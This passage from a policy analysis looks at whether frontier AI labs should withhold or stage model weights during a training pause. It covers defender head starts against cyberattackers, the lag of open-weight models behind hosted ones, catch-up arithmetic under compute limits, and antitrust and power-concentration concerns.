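The first part is the chance that defenders win the race with no time limit, and the second accounts for the planned release date. In the baseline, μ is 2.5, so deployment takes about five months on average. The best window lasts 1.72 years and has a 72% chance of success. A longer window would hardly help, because most adversaries who will win have done so by then. Commey also gives a case with slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), where a one-year window has an 11% chance of success.

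The window looks more useful in a rival simulation. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) simulates a contest over software flaws in weekly rounds. A defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or work it out from the patch, and write an exploit. If both sides get the same better model, the attacker benefits at least as much because it has fewer steps to complete. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender's losses almost unchanged.

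Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first brought the frequency back down to 0.27. The best head start was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, when there were two flaws, and 12 rounds when there was one. Across the model upgrades that Landolt and colleagues examined, early access for defenders was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations. Five security-expert personas, all played by GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates behind these results, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay. They treat the length of the head start as approximate.

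The two models differ most over what the attacker can do during the window. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that the attacker keeps the older model until the laboratory publishes the new one, whereas in Commey's model the attacker may get an equivalent first. With Commey's baseline rates, a 168-day window succeeds 58% of the time. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking, as UK AISI estimates, λ_S could be well above the baseline for anyone who can use them. An average wait of five and a half months would cut the chance of success to 47%. However, Commey warns against treating a lag between releases as an attacker's waiting time, and access to the same open-weight models would also raise λ_D.

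Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large US technology firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to those firms, the US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, but the number exploited did not change, so much of the fall came from the increase in disclosed flaws. These results support the claim that selected defenders can use a head start without giving attackers more to exploit, but they don't show that attacks became rarer.

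Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, reported about half as many in the selected firms' code and more in other firms' code, which may have spread some of the benefit to those firms. But Mosk concludes that restricted release makes software security unequal between firms in different countries.

The case for a window is weakest on coverage. Commey's formula for success treats all defenders as one representative defender, and leaves out defenders who were never selected, patches that don't work, slow installation and leaks. OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders is growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026). But ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that nobody compiling a list of approved organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. *Sovereign by necessity?*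 (2026) adds that price or another state's export decision can cut off a country's defenders while its adversaries keep using frontier models.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues from the same concern, that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Commey's model supports this argument only for defenders who can turn downloaded weights into working protection. Immediate release becomes less attractive if defenders take longer than adversaries to use the weights, even though both groups get them on the same day.

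Giving defenders early access may also change how attackers behave. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that searches its software for flaws before an attacker gets the same AI model. Making the bank liable for breaches encourages it to use this time well. But an attacker will hurry if it expects the bank to repair its flaws, so the bank's additional spending can exceed the harm it prevents. The best policy can be withholding, staged access or immediate release, depending on how much is lost by delaying wider access.

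### What decides the ranking

Commey combines these effects in a fuller model, where harm grows faster the further adversaries' capability exceeds defenders'. The welfare scores subtract harm from benefits, so a score closer to zero is better here. Their units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons are meaningful. The shares come from a test of 2,048 combinations of parameter values in the July 2026 version of the paper.

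| Policy | Baseline welfare | Share of settings where it ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window (1.72 years) | −1.067 | 32.1% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.8% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 15.9% |
| Immediate release, minimally restricted | −1.955 | 8.2% |

In Commey's baseline, safeguarded release scores 0.35 higher than controlled access. Under Commey's formulas, release gains 0.74 from broad benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, and 0.59 from a better balance between adversaries and defenders. It loses 0.60 through additional opportunistic misuse and 0.38 through irreversible losses once the weights are public. Without the assumed broad benefits, controlled access would score higher, even with everyone's substitution rate unchanged. Raising the misuse parameter from 0.62 to about 0.98, well within the range Commey tested, would also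 erase the lead.

The shares in the table depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access ranks first in 6.25% of settings with narrower ranges and 30.4% with wider ones, while the share for minimally restricted release rises from 0.6% to 16.6%. Opportunistic misuse affects the result for controlled access more than adversaries' speed does. Controlled access ranks first in 0.8% of the quarter of settings with the least misuse and 38.4% of the quarter with the most. Its share falls only from 25.7% in the quarter with the slowest adversaries, relative to defenders, to 11.4% in the quarter with the fastest.

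In a revised version of the paper, Commey also varies the size of the broad benefits and concludes that the ranking depends as much on those benefits and on rare, severe losses as on how quickly anyone finds a substitute. A release decision therefore has to consider whom withholding the weights would delay, but it also requires an estimate of how many new attackers a release would create.

### What happens to the rates during a pause?

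Commey does not model a pause. The calculations below are inferences from the formulas. They use invented rates and keep every other value at its baseline.

A binding pause stops other developers from training an equivalent model, which removes part of both substitution rates, but weights can still be stolen or leaked. Developers keep many copies of a model's weights during training, and *The Closing Window* (2026) describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A government could therefore stop all new training and still be unsure who has the last model's weights.

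Suppose that the adversaries' rate of 0.95 consists of 0.75 from models that others have yet to train and 0.20 from theft and leakage. Suppose also that the defenders' rate of 0.70 consists of 0.20 from such new models and 0.50 from other routes, such as access through a security company. If everyone obeys the pause, the rates fall to 0.20 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders. If only the developers that supply defenders obey it, the adversaries' rate stays at 0.95. The last row of the table assumes instead that defenders get 0.60 of their rate from new models.

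| Situation | λ_S | λ_D | Adversaries' extra access (discounted years) | Controlled access | Defender-first window | Immediate safeguarded release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.18 | −1.46 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Everyone obeys | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.64 | −1.05 | −0.88 | −1.11 |
| Only defenders' suppliers obey | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.41 | −1.61 | −1.07 | −1.11 |
| Everyone obeys, but defenders relied on new models | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −1.60 | −0.88 | −1.11 |

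The pause strengthens the case for withholding if everyone complies with it and defenders keep most of their other routes. Adversaries then wait five years on average and defenders wait two. Immediate release would add 0.90 to adversaries' capability at one year but only 0.58 to defenders', and controlled access becomes better than immediate release. A defender-first window of two years, the maximum Commey allows, is still better than either, because defenders get the model while adversaries are still waiting and everyone else gets it afterwards.

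A pause that only the defenders' suppliers obey has the opposite effect, because it takes substitutes from defenders without slowing adversaries. Controlled access then falls further behind release. This outcome would be most likely if developers outside the pause kept their new models private or sold them to hostile states. If they published the weights, defenders could download them too, and λ_D would fall less.

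The last row shows that even with full compliance, controlled access can do worse than with no pause at all. Adversaries are as slow as in the second row, but defenders have lost nearly every route to an equivalent model. Many small organisations could be in this position, since they rely on free downloads and have no place in a vetted programme. A government keeping weights private during a pause would have to give them another way to use the model, or the restriction could do more harm than the pause prevented.

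These figures assume that the changed rates are permanent. A two-year pause would change the comparison less, because developers would start supplying substitutes again when it ended. The figures also leave out the possibility that people could use published weights as the starting point for training that the pause forbids. In Commey's terms, this would increase the permanent loss from release, which is 0.38 in the baseline. In the last row, that loss would have to rise to about 0.87 before controlled access matched immediate safeguarded release. Commey's widest range goes up to 0.90, so someone who expected a release to wreck the pause could still reasonably prefer controlled access.

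Adversaries would probably also put more effort into theft. In Commey's formula for how hard each group works to find a substitute, closing some routes makes effort on the remaining ones more worthwhile. If theft and leakage rose from 0.20 to 0.40 in the second row, controlled access would score −1.30 and again fall behind immediate safeguarded release. Barnett and colleagues list the security of model weights and limits on open release as separate requirements for a halt. On these numbers, a laboratory that could not protect its weights would lose most of the extra reason a pause gave it to withhold them.

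## Would open-weight developers catch up during a pause?

A withheld capability could spread through theft during a pause. Open-weight developers could also build an equivalent model themselves if the pause leaves them free to train. How long this would take depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from following the leading developers.

### How large is the lag?

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best hosted ones, on average, since January. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months.

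The newest measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each major open-weight model's score on another general index and looked up when a publicly available hosted model had first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No open-weight model had beaten it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so figures from release days make open-weight developers look closer than they usually are. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

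Specialised tests mostly show a longer lag. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking, and is down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3 on a hacking-only version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture assembly.

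Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measures a model's hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to complete the tasks the model can do. It found that the best open-weight model was 5.7 months behind the best hosted model, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of these tasks has also been doubling every 5.7 months, so the open-weight model could handle tasks about half as long as the hosted model could.

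### Why the figures differ

CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier, while Barry puts it six to seven months behind. The choice of tests can make this much difference even within one field. UK AISI got both ends of its range from one model, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models four months older. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at long plans.

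Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees this as part of a wider pattern. He writes in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than proprietary ones. Anthropic sells proprietary models and so has a commercial interest in this claim, but UK AISI's results are consistent with it.

A lag in months is also different from a gap in capability. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, but the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Epoch's average gap of 8 points is about the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months, about twice the four-month lag.

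One reason for the mismatch is that hosted scores rise in jumps. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0 in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 in November). A method like Raschka's, which uses the first hosted model with an equal or higher score, could compare K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro and give a lag of five months, even though K2.6 scored lower. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

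The sources also differ on older releases. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* says that open developers took more than a year to replicate GPT-4's capability, with Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Raschka puts a model of that series and size only 71 days behind at release. The two estimates use different tests and measure different lags. The first is how long the public waited for an open model with a given capability, and the second is how long before the newest open-weight model's release its level had first been reached. The first matters more during a pause, because open-weight developers would be trying to match a fixed level of capability.

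All of these methods depend on hosted models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled its release in September. Internal models could therefore be pulling further ahead at AI research, as danielms believes, without this showing up in any public index.

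Some also claim that the public gap is widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation. It cites the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that counted against Chinese models, and Raschka's figure of 93 days comes from about the same time. No general measurement yet supports the nine-month forecast.

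### Kimi K3, close in general and far behind at hacking

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, according to Forkast (2026). Raschka puts the model 95 days behind the frontier at its open release. If Moonshot published the weights on schedule, that means the frontier reached K3's level on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested K3's hacking ability before the weights came out. In one test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

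K3 did better on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best hosted models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

K3's weakness at hacking gave defenders little extra time, because in August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking the same Chrome engine in Fasano and colleagues' tests. So a government estimating how long a pause would keep a dangerous ability out of public hands should look at the open-weight model that is best at that ability, which may not be the strongest overall.

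### If only the leading laboratories stop

The time needed to catch up is roughly

months to catch up = lag in months ÷ followers' relative pace

where a relative pace of 1 means that followers advance as fast as the frontier did before the pause.

| Lag at the start | Full pace | Half pace | Quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
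| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

Suppose that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stop training while everyone else continues at full pace. The followers would close a four-month lag in four months, and if they kept publishing their weights, anyone could then download a model as good as the best hosted one. If the leaders alone had observed the six-month pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute, with today's lag, the followers would have been two months ahead by the end of it.

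Four months may be too short an estimate. Moonshot's score on Epoch's index rose from 145.6 in November 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, it would take about seven months to close the average gap of 8 points. Unreleased models would widen the gap. If the leaders stopped with private models three months ahead of their public ones, a follower four months behind the public models would have seven months of progress to make up.

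A shortage of chips or data centres could also hold followers back. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites four months as the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built, and 12 months as the fastest planned time for a one-gigawatt data centre. A follower that needed a new data centre for its next model could spend the whole four months building it. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Z.ai has already delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

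A follower that catches up might also stop publishing its weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released GPT-1 openly and GPT-2 in stages, then kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors closed. OpenAI cited safety, but observers noted that the industry became secretive just as its models became valuable. A developer that had just taken the lead would have more to gain from secrecy than it did as a follower, and Alibaba has already withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. Still, weights at that level would become public if even one developer that reached it released them.

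At first, few people could run such a model on their own machines, but that could change fairly quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year of their release.

### How much do followers learn from the leaders?

If open-weight developers move at half their usual pace because they have no new frontier models to learn from, they will take eight months to close a four-month lag. The half-pace figure is a guess, because the true figure depends on how much they rely on distillation and on other people's methods, which nobody outside the companies can observe directly.

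Training compute offers some indirect evidence. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, over 11 times as much. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, six months of progress would have reduced what Moonshot needed by a factor of about 1.7. Distillation could account for some of the remaining difference, because a model that learns from a stronger model's answers can skip much of the compute-intensive trial and error. But Moonshot may simply have used its compute more carefully, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

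K3's results were uneven, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why it was so far behind at hacking. This is plausible, since hosted models refuse many hacking requests and a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. The explanation is less convincing for Chinese models in general, because Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached a high level at hacking despite the same refusals.

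According to Tom's Hardware, people widely believe that Chinese laboratories made their largest gains through distillation, though several of the laboratories deny it. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October. Hosted providers also hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this restriction. If open-weight models fall further behind in 2027, that would suggest they depended on distillation, but the effect would be hard to separate from that of the chip controls, which tightened at the same time.

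Other cases suggest that followers can make substantial progress on their own. DeepSeek released R1, the first strong open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, even though OpenAI had not published how it trained o1. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by applying reinforcement learning to its own K3, and the lag at release fell from 95 days to 64. Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it would learn by imitating a teacher model, although developers may use hosted models to write the tasks or grade the attempts.

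Followers would also keep most of the published methods they use now, because open-weight developers could still share technical papers with one another while the leaders paused.

Nor would distillation stop on the first day. The leaders' existing models would presumably stay on sale, and they would still be better than the followers' own. Followers could go on learning from them until they had nearly caught up, and would slow down as there was less left to learn. Suppose that they start at full pace and that their pace halves every four months. After t months they have made

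(4 ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/4))

months of progress at the old rate. They close a four-month lag in just under seven months. But their progress can never add up to more than 5.8 months, so a lag of seven months would never close. If followers depend on distillation this heavily, a pause by the leaders alone could hold for abilities where the lag is long, and would fail for those where it is short.

### If everyone above a compute limit stops

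With a limit on training compute that binds everyone, neither leaders nor followers can train larger models, so the hosted models that already exist keep most of their lead. Better data and algorithms would still bring some progress, as Finke points out. By Scher and colleagues' threefold yearly trend, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could do what GPT-5's training did after

log 6.6 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.7 years

counted from GPT-5's release. With a limit of 10²⁴, it would take 3.8 years.

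A pause would freeze the ranking of developers only if its compute limit were low enough to stop the followers too. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. All three are below the Sanders-Casar Act's limit of 10²⁵ and above the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft. The Sanders-Casar Act would forbid another training run the size of GPT-5's, but it would allow Moonshot to use better methods to train another model with as much compute as K2.5, which was already close to GPT-5 in capability. Followers could therefore keep gaining on the frozen frontier, much as they would if only the leaders had stopped. MIRI's limit would forbid these runs as well.

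K3 is much larger than K2.5, and training it may have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If so, the Act would have stopped Moonshot from training K3 and, during the pause, from developing it into K3.1 Pro.

The leaders could train smaller models too. They could distil them from their own strongest models, with full access to the reasoning they hide from customers, so they would probably stay ahead at any size the limit allowed. This is partly why some people complain that a freeze would entrench the leaders.

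### Do open weights slow the frontier?

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues that open weights slow the frontier by lowering the return on investment in it. Someone who wants slower progress could take this as a reason not to restrict open releases, even though open-weight developers could also threaten a pause.

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory spends $5 billion on a model that will earn $1 billion a month for a year, a profit of $7 billion. If an equivalent open-weight model appears after four months and halves the laboratory's monthly income from then on, the profit falls to $3 billion. Investors who expect this will put less money into the next model.

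Prices support the first step of the argument. On hacking tasks that both models could solve every time, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. By Mozilla's figures, hosted models account for about two-thirds of the world's AI work and 96% of the revenue, so moving the remaining third to hosted models at the same prices would increase their revenue by half. The revenue they lose from that third is probably smaller, since many people would use less AI at higher prices, but competition from open models may also be lowering hosted prices.

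The second step, from lower returns to slower progress, is weaker. A laboratory that expects a cheap equivalent in four months has a reason to release something better before then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Anthropic did not visibly slow down. It released Fable 5.1 in September, and by December Fable 5.2 had raised the top score on Raschka's index to 368, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. Progress might have been faster without K3, though, and an investment decision can take years to affect the models released.

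Financial markets provide another test, since prices should move if investors think open releases change what AI will earn. Björkegren studied 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed, and compared the typical change in US bond yields for the two groups from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Many of these windows overlapped, so a second analysis estimated the effect of each kind of release while allowing for several releases at once.

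Yields on long-term government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median release of a closed model and rose by about the same amount around the median release of an open one. Corporate bond yields moved similarly. The difference did not seem to depend on how good the model was, how close it was to the frontier, or, among open releases, whether a Chinese laboratory had made it. Investors may therefore expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently even when the technology is much the same.

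Bond yields provide little evidence about the return on building frontier models, however, because they reflect expectations about growth, inflation and borrowing across the whole economy. One explanation Björkegren offers is that open releases lead firms to borrow to invest, perhaps in computers to run the models themselves. That would mean more investment in AI, though not necessarily at the frontier. The result also depends on release dates being unrelated to whatever else was moving the market.

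Share prices would test Ball's claim more directly. Björkegren found signs that US technology companies closely associated with AI had lower returns around open model releases than around closed ones, especially in 2023 and 2024. This is what we would expect if Ball is right, but the results were too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The sample also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai and ends before K3, so it can't show how investors react to an open-weight model as close to the frontier as K3.

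Even if Ball is right about normal times, the same mechanism would put pressure on a pause that bound only the leading developers. They would depend on revenue from models they had already built, and those models would lose value each month as open-weight developers caught up. Under the four-month scenario, a company that had agreed to stop for a year would spend the last eight months selling models no better than those its customers could download. Its investors would want it to resume training well before the year ended.

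## Would a pause concentrate power in a few companies?

If the leading laboratories paused alone, they would probably lose their lead within months. Many of their competitors, however, fear that a pause would protect the leaders. They worry about two kinds of power. Market power is a company's ability to charge more or offer less because its customers have no better alternative. Political power is the ability to decide what other people may do, in this case with a technology that much of the economy already uses. Either can exist without the other. For example, a public agency that licensed every model might keep prices low and still decide who could use AI.

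### Who would gain from a freeze?

In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a September 2026 report by the US broadcaster NPR, David Bellamy predicts that after an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, and he puts its model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a "privately coordinated slowdown" would entrench the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, warned that smaller rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders or go out of business.

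To see how much a freeze could be worth, suppose the hypothetical laboratory builds a $5 billion model every year. Each model earns $1 billion a month for four months, then half that once an open-weight equivalent appears. A two-year freeze begins on the day the laboratory releases a model. If the freeze binds everyone, no equivalent appears and the laboratory doesn't have to build a successor. If only the leaders stop, the equivalent still appears after four months, and better models from the followers are assumed to take all the laboratory's customers in the second year.

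| Over two years | Income | Spent on models | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | $16 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Everyone stops | $24 billion | $5 billion | $19 billion |
| Only the leaders stop | $8 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion |

If a freeze binds everyone, the laboratory's profit more than triples. Of the extra $13 billion, $8 billion comes from the lack of competition and $5 billion from not building the next model. A real laboratory would probably gain less, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete on price and customers could still use existing open-weight models. Followers could also keep improving under a high training limit such as the one in the Sanders-Casar Act.

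Bellamy's complaint therefore holds for a freeze that binds everyone at a low limit. Frosst's is weaker, because a private agreement among the leaders could not stop Cohere from training. The result would look more like the last row of the table, unless the leaders also denied their rivals something they need, such as rented computing power, or persuaded the government to turn the agreement into law.

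Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would support slowing down if others did too. This condition is poor evidence of their motives. A company that wanted protection from competitors would set it, but so would someone who cared only about safety, since a pause that others ignore achieves little.

Small developers could also get exemptions. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies whose revenue or training budget is below a threshold. The exemption saves a small developer money while it grows. In a freeze, though, a developer that reaches the threshold has to stop while the leaders are still ahead.

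### The subscribers' lawsuit

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to offer their customers less. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

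Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs date the agreement mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, as a sign that coordination began earlier.

The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase from their complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

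Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Both remarks could help the plaintiffs, since Amodei acknowledged the legal risk and Altman's reply suggests that OpenAI went ahead anyway.

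The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay may not amount to one. Altman's firm commitment that day was to admit independent evaluators, which doesn't set any company's rate of progress. It may also be hard to show that subscribers lost anything, since OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol later that month and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 by December.

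If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, a good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that competitors could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let it leave the joint case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether an illegal agreement existed.

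A pause that Congress imposed would be different, because companies that obey a law have not made a pact with one another. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that lobby for a law, even when they hope it will hurt their rivals. The leading laboratories could therefore legally campaign for a freeze that protected them. Such a freeze might entrench them more than a private pact would, because a law can bind rivals that never agreed to it. But legislators would have to debate it in public, and they could add an end date or limits on prices, which nobody outside a private pact could insist on.

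A court could also order a halt. In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. If the groups won, the companies would be obeying a judge, so the subscribers' objection would not apply. Bellamy's objection would not apply either, because his institute is not a defendant and could use the time to catch up.

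### Can open weights keep control from a few?

A freeze would give the leading companies less power if people could turn to models that no provider controls. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, makes the case for such models. Nvidia's copy, dated 24 July, lists 25 signatories, Krikorian counts 35, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports 77 within days. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists 273, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. The letter concerns possible US restrictions on open weights and doesn't mention a pause, so OpenAI could sign it and still support pacing.

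The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and gives a few providers control of critical technology. With open weights, many organisations can adapt and sell the same model, and customers can keep what they have built if they change supplier.

Governments have also begun to worry about this dependence. After the US order that took Fable 5 offline, French president Emmanuel Macron suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared Washington might "flip the switch", according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). Kahn cites a Financial Times report that the British government was studying what the country would lose if it were cut off from frontier models. A country with its own copy of an open-weight model avoids this risk.

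But open weights also remove a company's power to refuse a government. In February 2026, Anthropic rejected Pentagon demands to drop its safeguards on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and in March a judge blocked the blacklisting, according to PPC Land. A private company's veto over military policy is uncomfortable, but it was also a check on the state. With an open-weight model, the Pentagon could have removed the refusals itself, as could a government that wanted to spy on its opponents.

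Krikorian, explaining why Mozilla signed the letter, thinks that power is moving from models to the harness, the surrounding software that determines what a model can access, remember and do. He compares users of this software to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software. A company that stores years of its work in one provider's harness may find it hard to leave, even if an equally good open-weight model is free. Krikorian therefore advises developers to use open harnesses, store their data in portable formats and keep a second model ready. This advice is sensible, but it also implies that publishing weights spreads power less than many of its supporters claim.

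### Who can afford to run a very large model?

Hardware also limits who can run these models. Even the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least 18 H100s, which would cost around $560,000 at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, before electricity and staff. The chips for the uncompressed version would cost about $2.2 million. A university, a city or a medium-sized company could afford the hardware for the compressed version, but most households could run only smaller models.

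Two organisations with the same weights can also do very different amounts of work with them. Mistral's 3,800 chips could run about 210 copies of the 18-chip set-up at once. If AI systems do more of the world's research, persuasion and hacking, an organisation with 210 copies will have far more influence than one with a single copy. In Kahn's account, Amodei similarly thinks that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this because they need computing too. He has a commercial reason to play down open models, but the difference in the number of copies supports his point. The letter's signatories seem to see the problem too, because they ask for more computing for start-ups and researchers.

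Still, a customer can benefit from open weights without buying any chips. Several companies can host the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than the others. Customers of a closed model can cite this alternative when they bargain with their provider, even if they never switch. Open weights protect customers most on ordinary work that a slightly older model can do, and least on tasks that only the best closed model can do.

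During a pause on training, customers could still protect themselves by threatening to leave hosted models for open-weight ones, which would fall no further behind if no new hosted models appeared. The Sanders-Casar Act would weaken that threat by banning fine-tuning of the largest models, because many businesses need to adapt a model before they can use it. A lawmaker who wants a pause without entrenching the leading companies has a reason to let people keep running and adapting the models they already have.

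### Would a halt concentrate power less than a race?

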